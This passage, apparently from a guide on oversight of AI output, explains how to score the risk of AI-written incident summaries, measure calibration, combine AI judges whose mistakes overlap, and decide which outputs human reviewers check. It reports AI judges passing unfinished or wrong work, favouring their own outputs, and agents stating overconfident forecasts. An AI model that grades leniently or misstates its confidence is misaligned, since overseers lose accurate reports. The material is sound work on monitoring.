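- The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a sound one. Lower is better.
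- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The table applies them to the invented workload, in which the 500 riskiest summaries include 120 of the 200 wrong ones.

| Risk score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong summaries among 500 reviewed |
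|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for every summary | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.50 | about 10 |
| 0.24 for 500 summaries, 0.0084 for the rest | 0 | 0.0171 | 0.78 | 120 |
| Half of those values | 0.010 | 0.0178 | 0.78 | 120 |

In the top row, every summary has the same score of 2%. This score is perfectly calibrated, because 2% of the summaries are wrong, but it is useless for sorting them. The bottom row holds the halved scores from the earlier example, which sort as well as the full ones, but a team that looked only at ECE would prefer the constant score. The Brier score reflects both calibration and sorting, but its values are close together here because errors are rare, so the team should compare them with the constant score's 0.0196.

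Zhang and colleagues' results show that a method can greatly improve calibration while improving sorting very little. On Humanity's Last Exam, their best method cut ECE from 0.66 to 0.03 compared with stated confidence, but raised AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. Its scores were therefore much better for estimating how many answers were wrong, but only slightly better for finding them.

A low ECE can also hide a serious underestimate of the errors among the outputs that nobody reads. If the agent scored the 500 riskiest summaries at 0.24 and the other 9,500 at 0.001, ECE would be only 0.007. But the scores would imply fewer than 10 wrong summaries among the 9,500, when there are 80. Lin and colleagues also note that changing the number of groups can change which of two methods scores better.

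A risk-coverage curve is closer to the decision the team faces. It shows how the error rate among unreviewed outputs changes as the team accepts more outputs without review, starting with the safest. In the workload, the error rate is 0.84% if the team accepts the 9,500 safest summaries and 2% if it accepts all 10,000. If every summary had the same score, the error rate would be about 2% at every point on the curve.

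The team can find some faults in a scoring method without any marked outputs. It can count how many summaries share the same score, rerun the scoring to see whether the order changes, and check whether long summaries always score as risky. It can also add up each method's scores to get the number of wrong summaries that method predicts. If one method predicts 200 and another predicts 900, at least one of them is miscalibrated. But two methods could both predict 200 when the true number is 600, and the team would need verdicts on actual summaries to find out. If those verdicts are reference judgements, measures based on them show how well the scores predict the reviewers' opinions, including their mistakes.

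### Confidence after reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems that software can check, such as mathematics and code. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer gets the same reward however confident the model is. Training on human preferences can make overconfidence worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that models' next-token predictions are fairly well calibrated before such training and much less so afterwards. One cause is that the reward models used in place of human raters often favour confident answers, whether or not they are right.

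Fan and colleagues' results complicate the idea that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 44% of their mathematics problems and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.47. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it solved 71% and its ECE was 0.20. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 0.91 both before and after training, and its calibration improved because it solved more of the problems.

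One remedy is to include confidence in the reward. *CALIBER* (2026) describes RLCR, a method that subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. The reward is a − (q − a)², where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A correct answer at a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.04 at 0.2. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 maximizes the expected reward.

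In Fan and colleagues' tests on code, RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.075, compared with 0.18 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but its accuracy was lower, at 55% compared with 58%. When they trained the model on mathematics and tested it on code, its ECE was 0.23. A supervisory agent should not assume that a model that is well calibrated on mathematics will be equally well calibrated on incident summaries.

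Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses their relative probability as the score instead of asking the model to write a number. This gives a continuous scale, which training can adjust directly. On mathematics, 98.6% of the most confident half of answers were correct, compared with 92.7% under ordinary reinforcement learning. CREDO also gave 372 possible cut-off points instead of 21. Part of the benefit is available without retraining. When Fan and colleagues averaged all the numbers the ordinary model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

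The confidence levels a model tends to state before reinforcement learning also limit the effect of the new rewards. The model learns from its own attempts, so if it almost never states a confidence of 0.3, training has few chances to reward it for doing so. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes an extra round of supervised training beforehand to change which levels the model tends to state. The extra round improved both calibration and ranking with five reinforcement-learning methods, without reducing accuracy.

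### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

An AI agent's confidence in each step of a multi-step run can be accurate while its confidence in the whole run is badly wrong. Lin and colleagues prove this using the example of a coin.

An agent's run succeeds only if both of its steps succeed. A single toss of a fair coin decides whether both steps succeed or both fail. The agent gives each step a confidence of 1/2, which is perfectly calibrated because each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two confidences gives 1/4, but the run's probability of success is 1/2.

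If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each step still succeeds half the time. A confidence of 1/2 is therefore still perfectly calibrated, and the product is still 1/4, but the run can never succeed. The step confidences are the same in both cases, while the run's true probability of success is 1/2 in the first and 0 in the second, so no formula that uses only the step confidences can be right in both.

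The missing information is how the steps depend on each other. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both probabilities at 1/2, this gives 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. For longer runs, the correct method is to multiply together each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. With two steps, that gives 1/2 × 1 under the first rule and 1/2 × 0 under the second.

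The proof also depends on what counts as a successful step. Lin and colleagues consider a definition under which a step succeeds only if the whole task can still be completed afterwards. With this definition, the first step would always fail under the second rule, and the contradiction would disappear. But nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is working, because it depends on what happens later.

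Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no errors by then, but 62% had none. By step 50, the predicted share was 14% and the observed share was 27%. More runs were free of errors than predicted because errors clustered in the same runs.

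### How agents' confidence changes during a long run

Lin and colleagues tested whether four models, acting as agents, could forecast their own success. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, in at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B each did more than 400 runs of household tasks in ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per run. At every step, the agent gave an estimate of how likely it was to complete the whole task.

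Lin and colleagues then treated each step as a checkpoint and paired the forecast made there with the final outcome of the run. Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint ECE, is the ordinary ECE computed over all these pairs. A team that can't judge every action can still use it, because only the final outcome of each run has to be judged. Longer runs have more checkpoints, so they carry more weight.

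The baseline for comparison with the forecasts was a simple statistical model whose only input was the number of steps the agent had taken. The gaps in the table are the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps | Did the forecasts rank runs better than the step count? |
|---|---|---|---|
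| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 | Slightly, but the difference may be chance |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 | No, and they did worse than chance |

In ALFWorld, the step count alone gave an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the agents' forecasts. Step count works there because successful runs finish early, while failing ones continue towards the step limit. On HotpotQA, Gemini's runs were nearly all short, so the count carried almost no information. Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the count did, but they were far too optimistic and their calibration was worse than the baseline's. A supervisory agent should at least check whether an agent's stated confidence adds information to the step count, which is available without extra work.

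All four models were more overconfident late in a run than early on, which a single average can hide. For example, 300 early checkpoints and 100 late ones might all have a forecast of 60%. If 70% of the early ones and 30% of the late ones belong to successful runs, the overall success rate is exactly 60% and the pooled ECE is zero. Qwen2.5-32B's pooled ECE of 0.125 combined underconfidence of 17 points at the first step with overconfidence of 32 points at the sixth. When Lin and colleagues corrected the forecasts with one adjustment for all steps, the pooled ECE fell to 0.028, but the late overconfidence remained almost unchanged. Measuring the gap between forecasts and success rates separately at different points in the run, and keeping its sign, makes this pattern visible.

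The three open-weight models are small by current standards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested only on the short task, where it had just 13 late checkpoints. The study therefore gives good reason to check for late overconfidence, but it doesn't show how large the overconfidence would be in today's strongest models over 50 steps.

The ALFWorld runs also show why a warning has to come early. In runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through on average for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and both models stated about 85% confidence in that action. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but no more than 10% of them succeeded, because the agent had used up too many of its steps. A forecast of failure may therefore be accurate but come too late to act on, so a high chance of failure does not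 necessarily make stepping in worthwhile.

Other methods score the run as a whole. Bouchard and Chauhan had five models carry out tasks such as airline and retail customer service, then reran each task three times and compared the runs. One measure divides the number of kinds of action that two runs share by the number that appear in either. If the agent searched the logs, restarted the server and notified the customer in one run, but did only the first two in another, the score is 2/3. A second measure uses another model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. These comparisons were often the best predictors of success. Among methods that need little computation, asking the agent to assess its own run was usually the best. Rerunning a task requires a safe copy of the environment, though, because repeating actions such as restarting a database could disrupt a live system.

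Token probabilities were much less dependable. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecoms support, AUROC was 0.23 using the agent's first action and 0.73 using the average over all its actions. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because each set had only 50 to 200 tasks. No type of score worked reliably for every model and task.

Zhang and colleagues extracted more information from token probabilities by describing each run with 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps and how much it varies within one. A simple statistical model can then learn from a few hundred past runs which patterns go with failure. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07 on SimpleQA, 0.10 on GPQA and 0.03 on Humanity's Last Exam. An AI judge graded those runs, and it agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a sample. Because the judge disagreed with the experts on 5–10% of the sample, which is more than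 the lowest ECE of 0.03, the true calibration error could be noticeably larger.

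## Using several AI judges, and allowing for the mistakes they share

Sampling one model repeatedly won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. To catch such mistakes, the supervisory agent can compare the verdicts of several AI judges, which are language models that grade another model's output. Without an answer key, the team can't count the judges' own mistakes, so it has to infer what it can about them from where the judges agree and disagree.

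### What disagreement proves

Suppose two judges each mark the same 100 summaries right or wrong, and they disagree on 30. In each disagreement, exactly one judge is mistaken, so the two judges make at least 30 mistakes between them, and at least one judge makes 15 or more. Their agreement on the other 70 doesn't show whether they are correct, because they could both be right about all 70 or both be wrong about all 70.

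*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds an alarm from this reasoning. The team sets a minimum accuracy for its judges. A program then checks, for every possible mix of correct answers, whether all the judges could meet that minimum. If no mix allows it, at least one judge must fall short, and the alarm goes off. There are no false alarms if the questions have correct answers.

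The worked example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders read two chatbots' answers and choose A, B or a tie.

| Grader | Chose A | Chose B | Chose a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose the team requires each grader to be right on more than two thirds of the true As, of the true Bs and of the true ties. GPT-4 chose A only four times, so it can meet the requirement only if there are at most 5 true As, since four out of six would be exactly two thirds. In the same way, the benchmark's authors chose B ten times, which allows at most 14 true Bs, and GPT-4 chose a tie three times, which allows at most 4 true ties. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must have failed the requirement.

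In a longer paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any accuracy requirement above 46% would set off the alarm, but the published counts don't support that figure. If the correct answers were 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, both graders could be right on at least two thirds of each, so a 50% requirement would not set off the alarm. Yet GPT-4 agreed with human experts on only one of the seven comparisons that the experts called ties. The alarm can therefore miss a serious failure even when the graders clearly disagree.

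Comparing judges' verdicts item by item can reveal more than comparing their totals. For example, two judges might each reject 50 of 100 summaries but never reject the same one. They then disagree on all 100, so at least one of them is wrong at least half the time.

Corrada-Emmanuel compares this alarm to a smoke alarm, since neither identifies the cause of the problem. Either judge could be at fault, or the task could be flawed because some of the comparisons have no correct answer. If all the judges make the same mistakes, the alarm doesn't go off.

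A team can catch some shared mistakes by asking each judge about a claim and its opposite, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) do in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two judges accept both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", the team can tell that they share a mistake without doing the arithmetic. If both judges accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the team can count 6 shared mistakes. It misses the other 4, because accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one looks just like a correct answer.

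Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models this way. On three sets of claims, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The check could prove only 2% to 11% of the accepted claims false.

A team with only one judge can use the test in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025), which repeatedly asks the judge for a similar example that meets the same written criteria. De Wynter proves that a judge that doesn't know the right labels has only a (1/4)³, or 1.6%, chance of passing three rounds. The proof takes the criteria as given, so the test can't reveal a gap in them.

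### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With three judges, the team can estimate how accurate each one is, if it is willing to make some strong assumptions. Suppose two judges are right with probabilities a and b, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). If x = 2a − 1 and y = 2b − 1, this simplifies to

2 × agreement rate − 1 = xy.

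Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of summaries, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Using z for the third judge, the formula gives xy = 0.48, xz = 0.32 and yz = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives x² = 0.64, so x = 0.8, y = 0.6 and z = 0.4. The judges are therefore right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

The equations have a second solution, in which x is −0.8 and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. To rule it out, the team has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

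The formula also assumes that each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs. In the invented workload, where 2% of summaries are wrong, three judges that passed every summary would always agree, so the formula would estimate each judge's accuracy at 100%. Yet they would catch none of the 200 wrong summaries.

The assumption that mistakes are unrelated is the hardest to defend. In the earlier example where a fifth of the summaries misled most reviewers, each reviewer was right 75% of the time. If three judges had the same weakness, any two of them would agree on 80.5% of summaries, compared with 62.5% if their mistakes were unrelated. The formula counts the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it estimates that each judge is right 89% of the time instead of 75%.

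The general form of this method is the Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979 as a way to assess doctors without knowing the true answers. It starts with a guess at the correct verdicts, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. It then gives the more reliable judges more weight, revises the verdicts and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Each judge has separate error rates for right and wrong outputs, so the model doesn't need a judge to be equally accurate on both. It still needs the judges' mistakes to be unrelated among outputs with the same true verdict.

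### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether more than 350 models make mistakes independently. Using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

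Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key for the others. A model that shared the judge's wrong answer got credit for it. The judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they marked as wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges graded free-text answers. They measured how alike two models are as

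(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes would show. Suppose two judges give right-or-wrong verdicts and are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of cases. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also takes into account which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

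Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the solutions. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable models made mistakes that were more alike.

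### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how this overlap affects a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge assessed 1,000 items from each of three language tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The reference judgement for each item in these three tasks was the majority verdict of 100 people. In a fourth test, RewardBench, which has its own answer key, the judges chose the better of two AI answers.

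| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Predicted majority if judges were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The last column comes from a formula that survey statisticians use:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

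where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their mistakes. If each vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary just as much. When r is 0, all n votes count in full, and when r is 1 the whole panel is worth a single vote.

On MNLI, r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Nine judges would be worth two votes if r were about 0.44, which is what Kohli measured on RewardBench. Adding judges hardly helps at that correlation, because the number of effective votes approaches 1/r as judges are added. Even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes.

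The judges also made shared mistakes when their verdict was unanimous. All nine agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be fair readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of the items. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

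The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all four tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern for 15 models answering legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%, though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A team without an answer key can't use this finding directly, because it needs cases with known answers to find out which judge is best.

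The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the correlations could differ for today's models. But Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that better models share more mistakes, so a team shouldn't assume that newer judges are more independent.

### Why judges pass too many wrong answers

Judges often err in the same direction, by accepting work they should reject. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a finding by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on AI agents that operate computers. Accepting an unfinished task as a success accounted for two thirds of all the judges' errors and was the most common error for every judge. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses the term agreeableness bias for this pattern, in which judges are good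 at passing correct outputs but poor at rejecting wrong ones.

A judge given a reference answer can wrongly reject responses more often than it wrongly accepts them. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with access to the official answers graded GPT-4o's responses to legal questions. It accepted about 3% of the responses that people had marked incorrect and rejected 15% of those they had marked correct. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when judges graded exams without a rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Nearly all the benefit of the rubric came from the official answer it contained.

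Some judges, however, are too harsh. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), at least 97% of the judges' errors on a set of student essays were scores that were too low. A team therefore needs to check whether its judges tend to score its own kind of output too high or too low.

The team's own prompt can also make a judge lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the example verdicts in the prompt of a judge that graded answers to questions about videos. When most examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. Examples that were mostly rejections had almost no effect, so a team can't cancel leniency by adding them.

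Other biases affect comparisons between two answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour longer answers and their own outputs, and that fake references and rich formatting sway them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of the two answers changed 14.7% of the verdicts from a fairly strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, and 32% of those from the weakest judge. The supervisory agent can run each comparison in both orders and treat a reversed verdict as a sign of doubt.

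### Choosing more accurate or less similar judges

The earlier formula for an agent's two steps also gives the share of wrong summaries that two judges both pass. Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong summaries that each judge passes, and ρ is the correlation between the judges' mistakes. The table applies the formula to the 200 wrong summaries in the invented workload.

| Share of wrong summaries each judge passes | Correlation | Wrong summaries that both pass |
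|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 18 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 29 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 33 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 20 |

The correlations in this example are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured using probes on models' activations. They found 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example, switching to a judge from another family would catch 4 more summaries, while cutting each judge's misses from 30% to 20% would catch 13 more.

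Gorbett and colleagues' results show the same small effect. With one kind of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another kind, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would gain far more by measuring particular pairs on labelled examples than by relying on who made the models.

Kohli's results support the same conclusion. Each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar mistakes combined judges from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.39 would be worth about 3.5 effective votes, but Kohli leaves open how to find them.

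### Giving judges better or different evidence

Asking the judges to think harder about the same evidence doesn't make them more independent. When Kohli told them to reason step by step, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

The studies of legal answers and exams suggest that a reference answer makes judges much less likely to pass wrong work. A team without an answer key can sometimes supply a partial substitute, such as the database logs for an incident summary or a tool that recalculates the length of the outage. Gorbett and colleagues also compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no verdicts. The probes cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. This improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' mistakes were at least as correlated as those of the verdicts. The probes also had the advantage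 of learning from marked claims.

The case for giving each judge different evidence rests more on reasoning than on measured gains. A judge that reads only the raw logs never sees the mislabelled graph from the earlier example, so it can't be misled by it. It may make other mistakes, for example because the logs don't record what the engineer saw, but judges that read the report are less likely to make the same ones.

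### Modelling the overlap

A team can also keep its judges and combine their votes while allowing for shared mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this with a model from the physics of magnets, which gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly they tend to vote together. If three judges nearly always vote alike, their agreement counts for less than agreement among three independent judges. A fuller version lets these numbers differ between right and wrong outputs, so the pattern of agreement also helps show whether an output is right.

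In a test with ten judges, the model was fitted to their votes alone, without the correct answers. It was compared with a weighted vote that assumes the judges' mistakes are independent.

| Task | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Fuller model of the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 82% | 91% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 79% |
| Is a news summary correct? | 74% | 80% |

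These are large gains for a method that needs no marked outputs, but it does need many unmarked ones. The table's figures come from 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. About half the news summaries were wrong, compared with 2% in the invented workload, so a team with rare errors can't assume it will get the same improvement. The table compares only ways of combining votes, so it doesn't show whether ten judges do better than the best one alone.

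Kohli was more pessimistic about combining votes. The Dawid-Skene model scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below a simple majority vote. Across all four tasks, neither Dawid-Skene nor weighting judges by their known accuracy recovered more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges. Both methods ignore correlations between judges, so this doesn't contradict the gains above. But a third method that did use the correlations recovered 21% of the gap on RewardBench and did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

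Gorbett and colleagues prove that when two judges consistently accept a claim and reject its opposite, their verdicts alone can't show whether both are right or both are wrong. A model of the mistakes judges share can separate the two cases only by assuming something about how judges behave, and the team needs some human verdicts to test that assumption.

### Sending some unanimous cases to people

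Sending reviewers only the cases on which judges disagree would miss the wrong summaries that both judges pass, of which there are 33 in the example above with a correlation of 0.36. *Beyond Consensus* proposes a minority veto, which rejects an output if even a few judges object. This makes a lenient panel stricter, but it can't catch a wrong output that every judge accepts.

Gorbett and colleagues therefore looked for shared mistakes among the claims that two probes had both accepted. They trained a detector on the models' activations to rank these claims by how likely they were to be false. On four sets of claims, between 31% and 48% of the top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. A reviewer with time to check 100 of these claims would find several times as many errors by following the ranking as by choosing at random.

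The detector needs marked examples from the kind of work it will check. When Gorbett and colleagues trained it on other datasets, it did much worse. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 40% of the claims it flagged were false, barely more than the 36% expected from random selection. A simpler score ranks claims by how close the less certain of the two probes came to rejecting them. It needs no marked examples beyond those used to train the probes, and 23% of the claims in its top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 10% of claims chosen at random. Either ranking can miss mistakes that both models make with full confidence, so the team should also send reviewers a few randomly chosen unanimous cases.

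## Choosing which outputs go to a person

The supervisory agent now has a risk score for each of the week's 10,000 summaries, and reviewers have time for 500. Sending them the 500 summaries with the highest scores is best if every mistake is equally harmful, every review takes the same time and reviewers are equally good at spotting every kind of mistake. These conditions rarely hold in practice, so the agent needs a rule that accounts for these differences.

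### Chow's rule

The usual starting point is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for automatic classifiers. Let c be the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong output. The system should refer an output to a person when the chance that it is wrong is greater than c, because releasing it would then cost more on average than reviewing it. If a wrong summary wastes $500 of engineers' time and a review costs $10, the threshold is 10/500, or 2%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system keeps any case to which it assigns more than an 80% chance of being right. It doesn't need a more exact estimate, because the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%.

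The rule works only if p falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates. In the invented workload, the agent scored 500 summaries at 0.24 and the rest at 0.0084, so a review cost of 0.2 would send only those 500 to a person. If the scores were halved, as in the earlier example, the rule would send none.

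Chow's rule also doesn't account for how much time reviewers have. At a review cost of 0.005, it would send them all 10,000 summaries. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a variant by Pietraszek that minimizes cost while keeping the share of referred cases below a set limit. This variant is closer to what this team needs.

### From chance of error to expected benefit

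Chow's rule assigns every review the same penalty, regardless of what the reviewer does next. The version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty vary from case to case. The harm from a mistake can also vary, so the agent should multiply the chance of error by the loss, L, that a wrong output would cause. A review prevents that loss only if the reviewer notices the mistake, so the agent should also multiply by the catch rate, k.

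Reviewers can do damage as well. If they "correct" a share s of the sound outputs they see, and each spoiled output causes a loss of M, then

expected benefit of a review = p × k × L − (1 − p) × s × M.

When a spoiled output is as harmful as a wrong one, the benefit is positive only if p exceeds s / (k + s). With the workload's catch rate of 70% and spoil rate of 2%, that threshold is 2.8%. Among the 500 outputs with the highest risk scores, reviewers would fix 84 summaries and spoil about 8. Among 500 chosen at random, they would fix about 7 and spoil about 10. Those random reviews would make the week's output slightly worse, though the team might still want some of them as an audit.

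Both rates can vary with the conditions in which a reviewer works. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* compared two sets of verdicts on the same 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 2% of the healthy scans. When other radiologists read the scans as a single test batch without AI, they caught 81% but wrongly flagged 33%. An agent that fills the review queue with risky cases may change both rates, so the team should measure them on the mix of cases that reviewers actually get.

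### Ranking by benefit per minute

When review time is limited, the agent should divide each case's expected benefit by the minutes its review would take, then send cases to reviewers from the highest result to the lowest until time runs out. Suppose case A is a summary of a minor fault with an unclear cause, and case B is a summary reporting that an outage lost no customer payments. For simplicity, assume reviewers never make a correct summary wrong.

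| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 50% | 5% |
| Loss if wrong | 10 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 60% |
| Expected benefit | 1.5 | 30 |
| Review time | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Benefit per minute | 0.15 | 1.5 |

A minute of review is worth ten times as much on case B as on case A, but a ranking by uncertainty would put case A first because the agent is as unsure as it can be about that case. Ranking by uncertainty alone is wrong because it leaves out how much harm a mistake would do and whether a review would find it.

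The team has to estimate the losses, and its estimates may be poor. In this example, the order of the cases would change only if the true loss in case B were below 100, a tenth of the estimate. The result is more sensitive to reviewers wrongly rejecting sound summaries. If they rejected 3.2% of sound summaries like case B, and each rejection caused the full loss of 1,000, review would have no benefit on average. The harm would usually be smaller, such as an hour spent checking payments that were fine.

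The same rule changes the plan for the whole workload. Suppose a review normally takes 5 minutes, so the team has 2,500 minutes, and a wrong summary normally causes a loss of 10. Reviewing the 500 summaries with the highest risk scores catches 84 mistakes and prevents a loss of 840. Now suppose that 100 of the remaining summaries concern the payments system, where a mistake causes a loss of 500 and a review takes 10 minutes. Only 2 of the 100 are wrong, but each review still prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × 500 = 7, or 0.7 a minute, compared with 0.34 a minute for the high-scoring summaries. Reviewing all 100 leaves time for 300 of the high-scoring ones. The expected number of mistakes caught falls from 84 to about 52, but the loss prevented rises from 840 to about 1,200, so a team that judged its agent by mistakes caught would choose the worse plan.

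Working down this ranking is close to the best possible use of reviewers' time. The only loss comes at the end, when the next case is too long for the minutes left, and it can't exceed the benefit of that case. The benefit per minute of the last case reviewed also sets the threshold for new cases. If it was 0.3, a new ten-minute case should go to a person only if its expected benefit is above 3. This is Chow's rule again, with a threshold that rises in busy weeks and falls in quiet ones.

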